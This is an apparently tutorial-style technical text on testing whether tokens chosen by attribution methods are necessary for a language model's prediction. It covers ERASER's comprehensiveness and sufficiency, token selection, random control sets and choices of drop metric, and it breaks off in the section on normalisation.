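# Testing whether the tokens picked by an attribution method are necessary for a language model's prediction

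## What a necessity test asks

An attribution method scores each piece of a language model's input for its contribution to one particular output. A necessity test checks a claim, based on these scores, that the output depended on certain words. The experimenter removes those words, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the original output falls.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of attribution on these probabilities. The probability of a response given the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Models trained as classifiers,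 which dominate the early literature, instead output a probability for each of a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative". In both cases the output has a probability, and the necessity test tracks how that probability changes.

### Scores and what they claim

Attribution methods compute their scores in different ways. Gradient methods measure how sharply the output's probability responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Attention methods use the weights with which the model mixes information from different tokens. Leave-one-out deletes each token in turn and records the change in the output's probability. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the coefficients as scores.

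Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction, so somebody has to decide which scores to believe. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) ran LIME, leave-one-out and two gradient methods on one sentiment classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and each method gave different scores.

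Highlighted words can make sense to a reader without showing how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Neither property implies the other. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They are more worried about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending next to a highlighted explanation and assumes the highlights are the model's actual grounds.

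A test of faithfulness should not depend on human opinion of the highlights. It should not depend on the correct answer either, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. A necessity test therefore tracks the model's original output, whether or not it was correct.

### From erased pixels to ERASER

Researchers first developed the remove-and-rerun idea on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps that ranked regions of an image by their relevance to a classifier's decision. They overwrote small squares with random pixel values one at a time, most relevant first, until they had replaced about 16 percent of the image, and recorded the classifier's score at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall steeply, so they graded each heatmap by the area above the score curve. They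 also overwrote the squares in random order for comparison, and on one of their three image collections, a gradient-based heatmap did worse than the random order.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did something similar with text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. Some words had negative scores. For example, erasing "revelatory" made the classifier better at recognising an unfavourable review that praised one performance. They also trained a search procedure to find the smallest group of words whose removal flips a decision. Because the scores were based on the correct label, they worked well for finding a model's errors, which is slightly different from testing an explanation of what the model did.

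The two main measures in the later literature grew out of a problem with models that produce their own explanations. In the systems that *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) examines, one network selects a few words of the input (the "rationale") and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. The two networks can learn a private code in which the first selects the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The second can then infer the label from the word's position, so the selected words are sufficient for a perfect prediction but explain nothing. The paper therefore adds a requirement that the label be more uncertain given the remaining words than given the rationale, by at least a fixed margin. A fixed model under test has not learned any such code, so this problem does not carry over directly. But keeping a set of words and removing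 it are still separate experiments, and a set can do well in one and badly in the other.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned the two conditions into measurements called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is a benchmark of seven English datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, fact verification and question answering, in which human annotators marked the passages that support the answer. Methods had been hard to compare because earlier work used different data and measures, so ERASER provided common ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure faithfulness, and a separate group of measures covers plausibility, which is agreement with the human annotators. DeYoung and colleagues presented the measures as a starting point and did not claim they were the best available.

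### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $x$ be the input, $j$ the class the model predicts for it, and $m(x)_j$ the probability the model gives that class. Let $r$ be the selected set, the tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and $x \setminus r$ the input with those tokens deleted. ERASER's definitions are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

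Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the original prediction when the selected tokens are removed and the rest are kept, so a large value supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected tokens are kept, so a small value supports it.

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb and the ending is moving", and an attribution method ranks "superb" and "moving" highest. Deleting both words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Keeping only "superb moving" gives a probability of 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. The high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both favour the explanation. If the method had ranked "drags" highest instead, deleting it might have raised the probability to 0.97, for a comprehensiveness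 of −0.07. A negative value means the classifier became more confident in its prediction after the highest-ranked words were deleted.

ERASER's results show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. One of its datasets asks whether a clinical trial reported that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect some outcome. Attention scores agreed with the human annotations far better than gradient scores did, 0.506 against 0.016 on a scale that ends at 1. Yet deleting the tokens with the highest attention scores produced an average comprehensiveness of −0.002, against 0.046 for gradients, which means the model was on average no less confident in its predictions without the tokens attention picked. The classifier was weak and both changes were tiny, so this example illustrates the difference but doesn't settle whether attention is faithful.

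The two measures are still used, including on models newer than those they were designed for. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes them as widely adopted, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to examine how pruning attention layers affects explanations of large language models, removing or keeping the top 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Papers calculate and interpret the measures differently, so their figures can't be compared without first checking the formulas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of subtracting probabilities, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats low comprehensiveness as the good result, the reverse of ERASER's convention.

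A necessity test builds on comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the selected tokens are deleted. High comprehensiveness is evidence that the prediction would not hold without the selected set, but not that the set is complete. The 2025 survey nevertheless describes comprehensiveness as whether the selected tokens include *all* the features necessary for the prediction, and DeYoung and colleagues describe their aim in similar words. For example, a classifier might call "The film is not bad" positive with probability 0.75. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.03, so a set containing only that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.72. Deleting "bad" instead would also lower the probability enough to change the prediction, say to 0.30, yet "bad" is not in the set.

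### The test in four steps

On its own, a comprehensiveness of 0.55 has no pass mark and nothing to stand next to. The necessity test supplies both.

1. **Select a set.** The attribution scores, together with a rule fixed beforehand, determine which tokens to remove and how many. Without this step a researcher could try a dozen sets, report the one with the largest drop, and credit the attribution method with what the search found.
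2. **Ablate it.** Ablation means removing or replacing the tokens and running the same model again. This guards against accepting a highlight because it looks right.
3. **Require a minimum drop.** The original output's score must fall by at least an amount chosen in advance. Almost any edit moves a probability a little, and over thousands of inputs an average fall from 0.90 to 0.89 can be statistically solid and still mean next to nothing. The minimum keeps such a fall from passing as dependence.
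4. **Require a larger drop than matched control sets give.** A control set is a random set of the same size, taken from the same eligible tokens (those the experimenter allows to be removed) and ablated in the same way. This guards against blaming the selected tokens for damage that the loss of any tokens would have done.

A selected set must cause at least the minimum drop and a larger drop than the control sets, because meeting only one of these requirements isn't enough. In the film review, suppose the minimum drop is 0.20 and removing random pairs of words causes drops between −0.05 and 0.10. The pair "superb" and "moving" passes with a drop of 0.55. If the classifier were so brittle that removing any two words caused a drop of 0.50, the pair would still exceed the minimum, but its 0.55 would be weak evidence that those particular words were necessary. A selected set can also beat every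 control set while barely affecting the prediction, for example if its drop is 0.02 and the control drops are all near 0.01.

ERASER already contained most of this. It turned scores into sets of tokens, deleted those tokens, and reported results for random scores as a point of reference, but it set no threshold for passing. Jacovi and Goldberg would probably have approved of leaving out a threshold, since they argue against sorting attribution methods into faithful and unfaithful. Their reasons are that any explanation simplifies the model and that someone will always find an input on which it fails. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or even single inputs. A necessity test is compatible with this argument if its verdict applies only to the case tested and the size of the drop is reported alongside the pass or failure.

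### What "necessary" means here

"Necessary" has several established senses, which *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out. In logic, x is necessary for y if y never occurs without x. No experiment on one review could show that "superb" is necessary in this sense, and it isn't, because the classifier calls many reviews positive that do not contain the word.

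A probabilistic version of necessity measures how often x is present when y occurs. If 40 of 1,000 reviews that the classifier labels positive contain "superb", the word's necessity in this sense is 0.04. This figure describes a population of inputs and doesn't show what effect the word had on any single prediction.

The counterfactual sense, which Watson and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the one a necessity test uses. It is written

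$$\text{nec}(x, y) = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

and is the probability that the outcome would have been different ($y'$) if x had been absent ($x'$), given that x was in fact present and y in fact happened. With aspirin and headaches nobody can observe the alternative, because a patient cannot both take the pill and not take it. With a language model the alternative is just another piece of text. The experimenter can run it and look. The test also relaxes "different" to "lower by at least the minimum drop", so that it can register a loss of confidence that stops short of a changed answer.

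A necessity test also needs a replacement method, the rule for what stands in place of an ablated token. One option is to delete the token. Shilpika and colleagues instead keep its position and average over every token that could have stood there, weighted by probability. A token might matter under one method and not the other, so a finding of necessity holds only for the model, input, output and replacement method tested. Changing any of them requires a new test.

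Finding that a set of tokens is necessary also doesn't show that each token in it is necessary. Suppose that deleting "superb" alone lowers the classifier's output for the film review by 0.09 and deleting "moving" alone lowers it by 0.07. Neither word reaches the minimum of 0.20, although deleting both reduces the output by 0.55, because the classifier can largely rely on either word when the other is missing. Reading token scores as separate contributions relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently, and here they do not. A set may also pass with a member that contributes nothing, for example if "the" is added to the pair. If the attribution method had selected only "superb", the test would have failed even though the classifier was using the word.

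## Choosing the tokens to test

An attribution method scores every input token, but a necessity test removes a set of tokens. To choose that set, the experimenter has to decide which tokens can be removed, how to rank them and how many to take. Any of these decisions can change whether the set passes the test, so the experimenter has to make them all before measuring how much removal weakens the prediction.

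### From scores to a ranking

Many methods give signed scores. For the invented film review, suppose a method gives "superb" 0.30, "drags" −0.28 and "moving" 0.25. Ranking by signed score selects "superb" and "moving", while ranking by absolute value selects "superb" and "drags". Deleting "superb" and "drags" together would change the probability of "positive" very little, because deleting "superb" lowers it and deleting "drags" raises it. The pair would fail the necessity test even though every score had the right sign. A test that requires the probability to drop should therefore rank tokens by signed score.

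An input may have fewer tokens with positive scores than the planned set size. In that case, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a smaller set. The control sets then have to be the same size as the smaller set.

Absolute values make sense when a change in either direction matters. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's uncertainty about its answer to a medical exam question. Its classifiers give each answer a lower and an upper probability, and the gap, called the credal width, measures the uncertainty. A token can widen or narrow this gap, so the paper ranks tokens by unsigned scores and measures the absolute change in width.

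Gradient methods produce a number for each coordinate of a token's embedding, so they need one more rule to combine these numbers into a score for the token. Hase and colleagues add them. Achara and colleagues take the square root of the sum of their squares. The two rules can rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, with two coordinates, a token with contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 scores 0 under the first rule and 0.71 under the second, while a token with 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.6 under the first and 0.42 under the second.

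Tokens are also often fragments of words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unforgettable" into "un", "forget" and "table", with scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09. Each fragment ranks below a one-token word with a score of 0.15, though their scores total 0.31. Deleting only "un" would leave "forgettable", which has the opposite meaning, and this new word would cause the drop. Adding the fragments' scores and removing whole words avoids both problems, but favours words with many fragments.

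Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, name this dilution of scores as one reason why attribution works unevenly across languages. It can't be the main one. GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, and only 1.8 times as many for French. Yet sets chosen by attention had a win rate of 65.4 percent on Hindi and 15.8 percent on French. (The win rate is the share of random sets that the selected set beats, here when the model sees only the set and loses the rest of the text.)

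### Which tokens are eligible

Besides the user's words, the input to a current model often includes chat-template markers for whose turn it is, option letters in a multiple-choice prompt, and a prefix such as "Answer:" that shows where the answer goes. Removing these pieces can stop the model from doing the task at all, which lowers the probability of its answer for reasons unrelated to evidence.

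Achara and colleagues allow only tokens that contain a letter or digit and come from the question or answer options. This rules out special tokens, padding, formatting labels, punctuation and the "Answer:" prefix. The prefix must also be excluded because the classifier computes its output from the last token of the prompt. That token normally belongs to the prefix, and overwriting it would damage the output directly.

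Their random comparison tokens come from the same eligible positions. On 100 questions for each of two models, overwriting the top-ranked token changed the credal width (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.038 and 0.045 more than overwriting a random one did on average. If commas and brackets had been eligible, many of the random tokens would have been punctuation, and these differences would probably have been larger.

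*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for models that write out their reasoning about an image before answering. Image patches and question tokens are eligible, but the chat template is not. The generated reasoning stays fixed because it is the output being explained. Option letters and punctuation are also eligible, and they take up many of the top ranks. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two existing attribution methods ranked no image patch among their top ten tokens.

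The choice of pool can reverse a comparison between methods. Yuan and colleagues ran their tests once with only image patches eligible and once with question tokens as well. They scored each method by how fast the likelihood of the response fell as they removed the tokens that the method ranked highest, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. On a benchmark of questions that need the image, AttnLRP did better than FlashTrace with patches alone (0.384 against 0.394), but FlashTrace did better when question tokens were added (0.204 against 0.219).

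Achara and colleagues wrote a fictional patient description containing a test result that separates two plausible answers. The test result's highest-scoring token ranked 5th among the 29 tokens of the description, but 44th among all 205 text tokens of the prompt, which also included instructions, diagnostic rules and answer options. A top-five set would therefore include this token only if the candidates were limited to the patient description.

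A test can't detect dependence on tokens it never removes. In tasks that pair a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never remove the question, because it determines what the model should do with the document. That is reasonable, but it means their results can't show how far a prediction depended on particular words in the question. Likewise, if option labels are never removed, the test can't detect a model's reliance on the labels themselves. Anyone who reports that tokens are necessary should also list which tokens were eligible for removal.

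### Attention sinks

The first token of the input needs separate treatment. An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, gives each available token a weight and collects information in proportion to the weights. The weights must add up to 1, so the head has to assign them even when no token has useful information for it. In that case, trained models often put the weight on the first token or on a delimiter. A position that receives attention in this way, regardless of what it contains, is called an attention sink.

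Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and three other tokens 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, but takes almost no information from the first token, so its total output is small. One way to ablate a token is to block attention to it and rescale the other weights so that they add up to 1, as Hase and colleagues do. Blocking the first token raises the other three weights to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the head passes on ten times as much from those tokens as before. If many heads use the first token as a sink in this way, later layers receive signals far outside their usual range, and the probability of the original answer can collapse even if the first token is a word like "The" that has little to do with the answer.

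Scores based on attention weights tend to rank attention sinks at the top, so a set containing one could pass a necessity test with a very large drop. Sinks can also cause false failures. If the first token is eligible for the control sets, some of them will include it and severely disrupt the output, and a selected set of real evidence may then fail to produce a larger drop. It is safest to exclude the start marker and the first token from the pools used for both the selected and control sets.

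The damage also depends on the ablation method. Deleting the first word moves the next word into its place, where it may take over as the attention sink. Blocking attention to that position prevents this substitution.

### How many tokens to remove

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed number of tokens, and Achara and colleagues remove one. But the same number makes up very different shares of short and long inputs, and average document length in ERASER ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to 4,761 in another. A fixed fraction scales with length, but 1 percent of 16 tokens is less than one token, and 20 percent of 4,761 is 952 tokens, too many to be much of an explanation. DeYoung and colleagues also tried setting a separate number for each dataset, equal to the average number of tokens that human annotators had marked.

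The number of tokens selected can instead depend on each input's scores. If the five highest scores are 0.41, 0.38, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04, a rule that cuts at the largest gap between consecutive scores selects two tokens. Basu and Chakraborty cite Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) as finding that a study's conclusions depend on how many top tokens it takes. That paper's title, *Dynamic top-k estimation consolidates disagreement between feature attribution methods*, presents an input-dependent cutoff as the remedy.

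The number of tokens tested can vary between inputs, as long as the cutoff depends only on the attribution scores. If an experimenter keeps adding tokens to the set until the prediction changes, a drop is guaranteed, so the informative result is how many tokens it took.

Most benchmarks avoid choosing by averaging over several sizes. ERASER removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and reports the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

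$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big]$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of sizes, which is five, and $r_k$ is the selected set at the $k$-th size. No tokens are removed at $k = 0$, so the drop there is zero and the formula divides the sum of five drops by six. An AOPC therefore cannot exceed 5/6, even if removing 1 percent of the text lowers the probability from 1 to 0. The ERASER comprehensiveness scores for attention and gradients are averages of this kind.

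The drops below belong to three invented attribution methods.

| Share of tokens removed | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| AOPC | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

All three have the same AOPC. If the test requires a drop of at least 0.20 after removing 5 percent of the tokens, only B passes, but all three pass at 20 percent. B's full drop comes from removing the top 1 percent of tokens, while C shows no drop until 20 percent are removed.

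The average also depends on which sizes are included. Hase and colleagues average the drops at four sizes, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. On the same drops, that gives 0.345 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.35 for C, which puts B last. For a necessity test, the drop at one size chosen in advance is more useful than any of these averages, with the drops at the other sizes reported beside it.

Yuan and colleagues remove tokens in up to 20 steps and rescale each curve to start at 1 and end at 0. This rescaling discards the size of the drop, so a response whose likelihood falls from 0.90 to 0.88 after every eligible token is removed can score as well as one whose likelihood falls to 0.10.

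Basu and Chakraborty varied the set size from 10 to 50 percent for two small decoder models, GPT-2 and LFM2, on French and German sentiment data. For GPT-2 on German, gradients had a higher win rate than attention at 10 percent (54.5 against 47.2), but attention had a much higher one at 50 percent (66.6 against 42.0). Increasing the set size was enough to change attention's label in the paper from worse than random to faithful. For LFM2 on French, attention's win rate was 76.6 at 10 percent, 64.0 at 20 percent and 79.1 at 50 percent. Results for GPT-2 on French stayed close to 50 at every size.

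These win rates come from keeping the selected tokens, so they don't show how set size would affect a removal test. They also look unstable. At 20 percent, GPT-2 attention on French has a win rate of 49.0 in the sweep but 15.8 in the main results, so something besides set size must differ between the runs. Still, the reversal on German is large enough to make a single size a weak basis for ranking two methods.

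### Sets chosen by the drop itself

Some methods choose tokens using the same measure as the test. Leave-one-out, for example, scores each token by the drop that follows its deletion. If the test deletes only the highest-scoring token, it repeats a run the method has already made. The comparison with random tokens then cannot fail, because no other single token produces a larger drop, but the drop can still fall short of the required minimum. With larger sets, the test only partly repeats the method, because leave-one-out never measured the effect of deleting several tokens together.

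Searching over whole sets makes the problem worse. Suppose someone tries 1,000 random sets, keeps the one with the largest drop and compares it with 50 new random sets. All 1,050 sets are drawn the same way, so, ignoring ties, each is equally likely to have the largest drop. The selected set therefore beats all 50 controls with probability 1,000/1,050, or about 95 percent.

The usual p-value assumes that a set with nothing special about it would rank above all 50 controls only once in 51 times, or about 2 percent of the time. If that set was chosen as the best of 1,000, it will rank above them nearly every time. A fairer test chooses each control with an equally large search, so that the best of 1,000 sets is compared with the best of another 1,000.

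Hase and colleagues ran such a comparison, though to find better explanations. They trained BERT classifiers, which are small by today's standards, on six datasets and allowed each explanation method about 1,000 runs of the model. Random search scored random sets and kept the best. Their *parallel local search* ran ten searches of 100 steps, each starting from a random set. At each step, the search tried a nearby set, typically one with a single token swapped, and moved to it only if the score improved. LIME used almost all its runs to fit its linear model. The table gives average comprehensiveness in percentage points for classifiers with ordinary training.

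| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| SST-2 | 52.42 | 56.11 | 56.28 |

Local search did best on every dataset. Its largest leads were 20.8 points over LIME and 17 over random search, both on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, but its lead over LIME on MultiRC was too small to be meaningful. The SST-2 texts were short enough to check every possible set, and local search nearly reached the best possible score of 56.29. With the budget cut to 250 runs per set size, search methods did better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and worse in 8.

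Random search reports the best of many random sets, whereas a control set in a necessity test is a single random draw. LIME's set could cause a larger drop than nearly all such draws and still a smaller drop than the best of a thousand, so the random-search column doesn't show that LIME is no better than chance. LIME also has to give each token one score, and adding up separate scores can miss pairs like "superb" and "moving", where either word can stand in for the other. A search over sets measures the joint drop directly.

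Hase and colleagues recommend local search for producing explanations, provided the model has been trained on ablated inputs. This is hard to argue with if an explanation is defined as the set of tokens whose removal lowers the output most. The drop from removing that set supports the claim that the output depends on those tokens, but it isn't evidence for an attribution method that played no part in finding them.

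The search may also have found an oddity in how the model reacts to damaged text. The score of random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 when the BoolQ classifiers had seen ablated inputs in training. Measuring the chosen set again with a replacement method that the search never used would partly check for this.

### When the method and the test share a replacement

The overlap between Integrated Gradients and the test is less obvious. This method compares the input with an uninformative baseline, such as a row of mask tokens, and adds up gradients along the path between them. The token scores sum to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. If these outputs are 0.90 and 0.50, the scores sum to 0.40.

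Suppose the test replaces removed tokens with the same mask token. Removing all of them turns the input into the baseline, and the drop is 0.40 however the method divides the credit, so agreement at that point is not evidence for the ranking. For smaller sets, agreement is not guaranteed, but the method and the test still compare the input with the same alternative.

LIME had this kind of advantage in experiments by Hase and colleagues. They fitted it on inputs where they had blocked attention to random tokens, and they removed tokens the same way in the test. Integrated Gradients used a mask-token baseline instead. This difference may partly explain why LIME scored 52.02 on BoolQ and Integrated Gradients scored 16.80.

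The method and test used by Yuan and colleagues overlap less. Their method sets the balance between image scores and text scores by replacing tokens with padding and measuring how far the likelihood of the response falls. Their test does the same to question tokens but blurs image patches. Without the balancing step, their deletion score on images and text together worsened only from 0.187 to 0.200, so the shared measurement can't account for much of the result.

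Achara and colleagues compute attributions by comparing the prompt with other exam questions, but their test sets a token's embedding to zero. A success is stronger evidence than it would be if the test used the attribution baseline, because the ranking also holds under an ablation that the method never used. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a token can matter relative to another question and still make little difference when its embedding is zero. Running the test with both the method's own baseline and a different replacement would help distinguish a poor ranking from a mismatch between baseline and replacement.

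## Measuring the drop and setting a minimum

After removing the selected set and running the model again, the experimenter has two outputs to compare. A necessity test needs a measure of the change between them and a rule for how large the change must be. Either choice can turn a pass into a failure, even when the output is a single token or class label. (Longer outputs add problems of their own.)

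### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

A language model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. ERASER and some recent tests on decoder models measure the drop in probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and tracks the probability of the correct next token, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

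Probability is easy to understand, but it saturates. Once one logit is far ahead of the others, even a large change in it barely moves the probability. Two common alternatives are the log-probability, $\ln p$, and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The table compares them.

| Change in probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
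| 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.303 | 2.31 |

A fall in probability from 0.6 to 0.5 is about eleven times as large as a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, but in log-odds it is less than a fifth as large. Log-probability doesn't help with confident predictions, because the logarithm only stretches the scale near zero.

Which measure is better depends on what the drop should show. When an output's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the model produces some other output once in 100 runs instead of once in 1,000. Someone who asks a single question will hardly notice, but a filter that runs a million times a day will produce 10,000 other outputs instead of 1,000. Log-odds reflect that tenfold increase, but they also drop by the same 2.3 when the probability falls from 0.999999 to 0.99999, which few people would call dependence.

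Saturation also affects attribution methods. Jantsch and colleagues explain the target token's logit instead of its probability, partly because gradients through the softmax vanish when the model is very confident. They acknowledge that the target's logit doesn't reflect evidence that works by suppressing competing tokens. This makes the raw logit a poor measure for a necessity test. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5, "Lyon" has 4, and no other token matters. If removing a word leaves "Paris" at 5 but raises "Lyon" to 7, the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.73 to 0.12.

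### Comparing with a named alternative

The *logit difference* compares the original output $a$ with one alternative $b$:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_a - \ell_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

In the example, the logit difference falls from 1 to −2, a drop of 3. The logit difference doesn't saturate, and it equals the log-odds when there are only two possible outputs.

The measure doesn't change when both candidates' probabilities fall by the same factor. If removing some words lowers "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.10 and "Lyon" from 0.08 to 0.01, "Paris" is still ten times as likely as "Lyon" and the drop is zero, even though the model now puts most of its probability on other words. The measure therefore suits the question of why the model preferred "Paris" to "Lyon", where words that only led it to name a French city shouldn't count, but not the question of why it said "Paris" at all.

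The choice of metric has affected results in activation patching, a technique that copies internal activations from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) applied it to factual recall in GPT-2 XL and used a ratio to describe how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. Under one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. Under another, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. These experiments altered internal activations, not input tokens, but the softmax distorts both kinds of experiment in the same way.

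A logit difference also requires someone to choose the alternative token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain errors that small Qwen3 models make on standard benchmarks. They find the first token at which a response goes wrong, then look for a *contrast token* that the model could have produced instead and that would put the response back on a correct path. They take the highest-ranked such token from the model's ten most likely. If none works, they try the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also fails, they choose a token by hand.

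Many errors have no such token. This step excluded 67.3 percent of the failures on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 68 percent on GAIA2, which tests agents that use tools. It excluded smaller shares of the failures in mathematics (37.7 percent) and programming (36.8 percent). The rule gives clean comparisons, but only for errors that a single token can repair, so the findings may not apply to other errors.

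The choice of alternative also affects which tokens rank highest. Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.51 of the top ten contributing tokens stayed the same. They treat this as evidence of stability, which is fair for a general diagnosis. But a necessity test that removes two or three tokens might still remove different ones if the alternative changes, so the experimenter should choose the alternative before computing the scores and use the same one to measure the drop.

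### Distance between whole distributions

Another option is to compare the probabilities of all possible outputs before and after ablation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the distribution on the full input and $Q$ the distribution on the ablated input,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after ablation captures changes in every output, including those the tester didn't choose to track, but it doesn't show whether the original answer became more or less likely. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives "positive" a probability of 0.6. If ablation raises this to 0.9, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the ablated one is 0.31 nats. If ablation lowers it to 0.3, the divergence is only 0.19, even though the probability of the original answer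 has halved. A large divergence therefore shows that the tokens affected the output, but doesn't show that they were necessary for the original answer.

KL divergence also shrinks small changes, because it grows roughly with their square. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.49 gives 0.0002, and a fall to 0.48 gives 0.0008. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a curve that starts flat and then rises suddenly, even when the experiment changed the model's final activations at a steady rate. The paper suggests that the logarithm may exaggerate this shape, though its overall results were similar when it used an ordinary distance between activations.

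Rounding errors can matter too when divergences are very small. A true KL divergence can't be below zero, but PyTorch can return negative values, as the title of *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) indicates. The paper offers a corrected calculation that gave no negative results on more than 7 million samples. A test that compares two tiny divergences should check that they are larger than the rounding error.

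### Whether the prediction flips

The simplest measure is whether the model's top answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures for exploration, where many components may each contribute partially, but describes yes-or-no measures as a good fit for confirming a hypothesis. A necessity test is closer to confirmation, and a changed answer is easy to understand.

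Whether a prediction flips depends heavily on the probability the model originally gave it. With two possible answers, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction, but a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't.

Chan and colleagues tested how often flip measures and comprehensiveness ranked a real explanation above a set of random scores, using 8,000 such pairs for each of three text-classification datasets. For BERT classifiers, comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation higher 76.7 percent of the time on average. The fraction of tokens that had to be removed to flip the prediction did so 67.6 percent of the time. Checking for a flip after removing only the top token did so 8.1 percent of the time.

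The last figure understates how well the measure did, because removing one token rarely flips a prediction, so most pairs were ties, and ties counted against the measure. Comprehensiveness also had the advantage of removing up to half the text. The comparison with the fraction of tokens is more informative, though Chan and colleagues point out a weakness in that measure. If the classifier predicts the same class for an empty input as for the full text, removing tokens is less likely to flip the prediction, however good the explanation is.

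Tan and colleagues found it easy to change the model's top prediction in cases where it had failed a benchmark. In 60 such cases, they masked the top-ranked tokens one after another until the model's first choice was no longer the error. With AttnLRP's rankings, this took 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded. With a plain gradient method's rankings, it took 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7 percent of cases. They call this a "fix", but the new first choice can be another wrong token. They also didn't test a random ranking, so we can't tell how many arbitrary tokens would have been enough.

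### Normalising by the total possible drop

A drop of 0.10 is large if removing the entire text would only lower the probability by 0.12. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore divide comprehensiveness by the drop from removing everything, which they call the *null difference*:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j)}{\max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j)}$$

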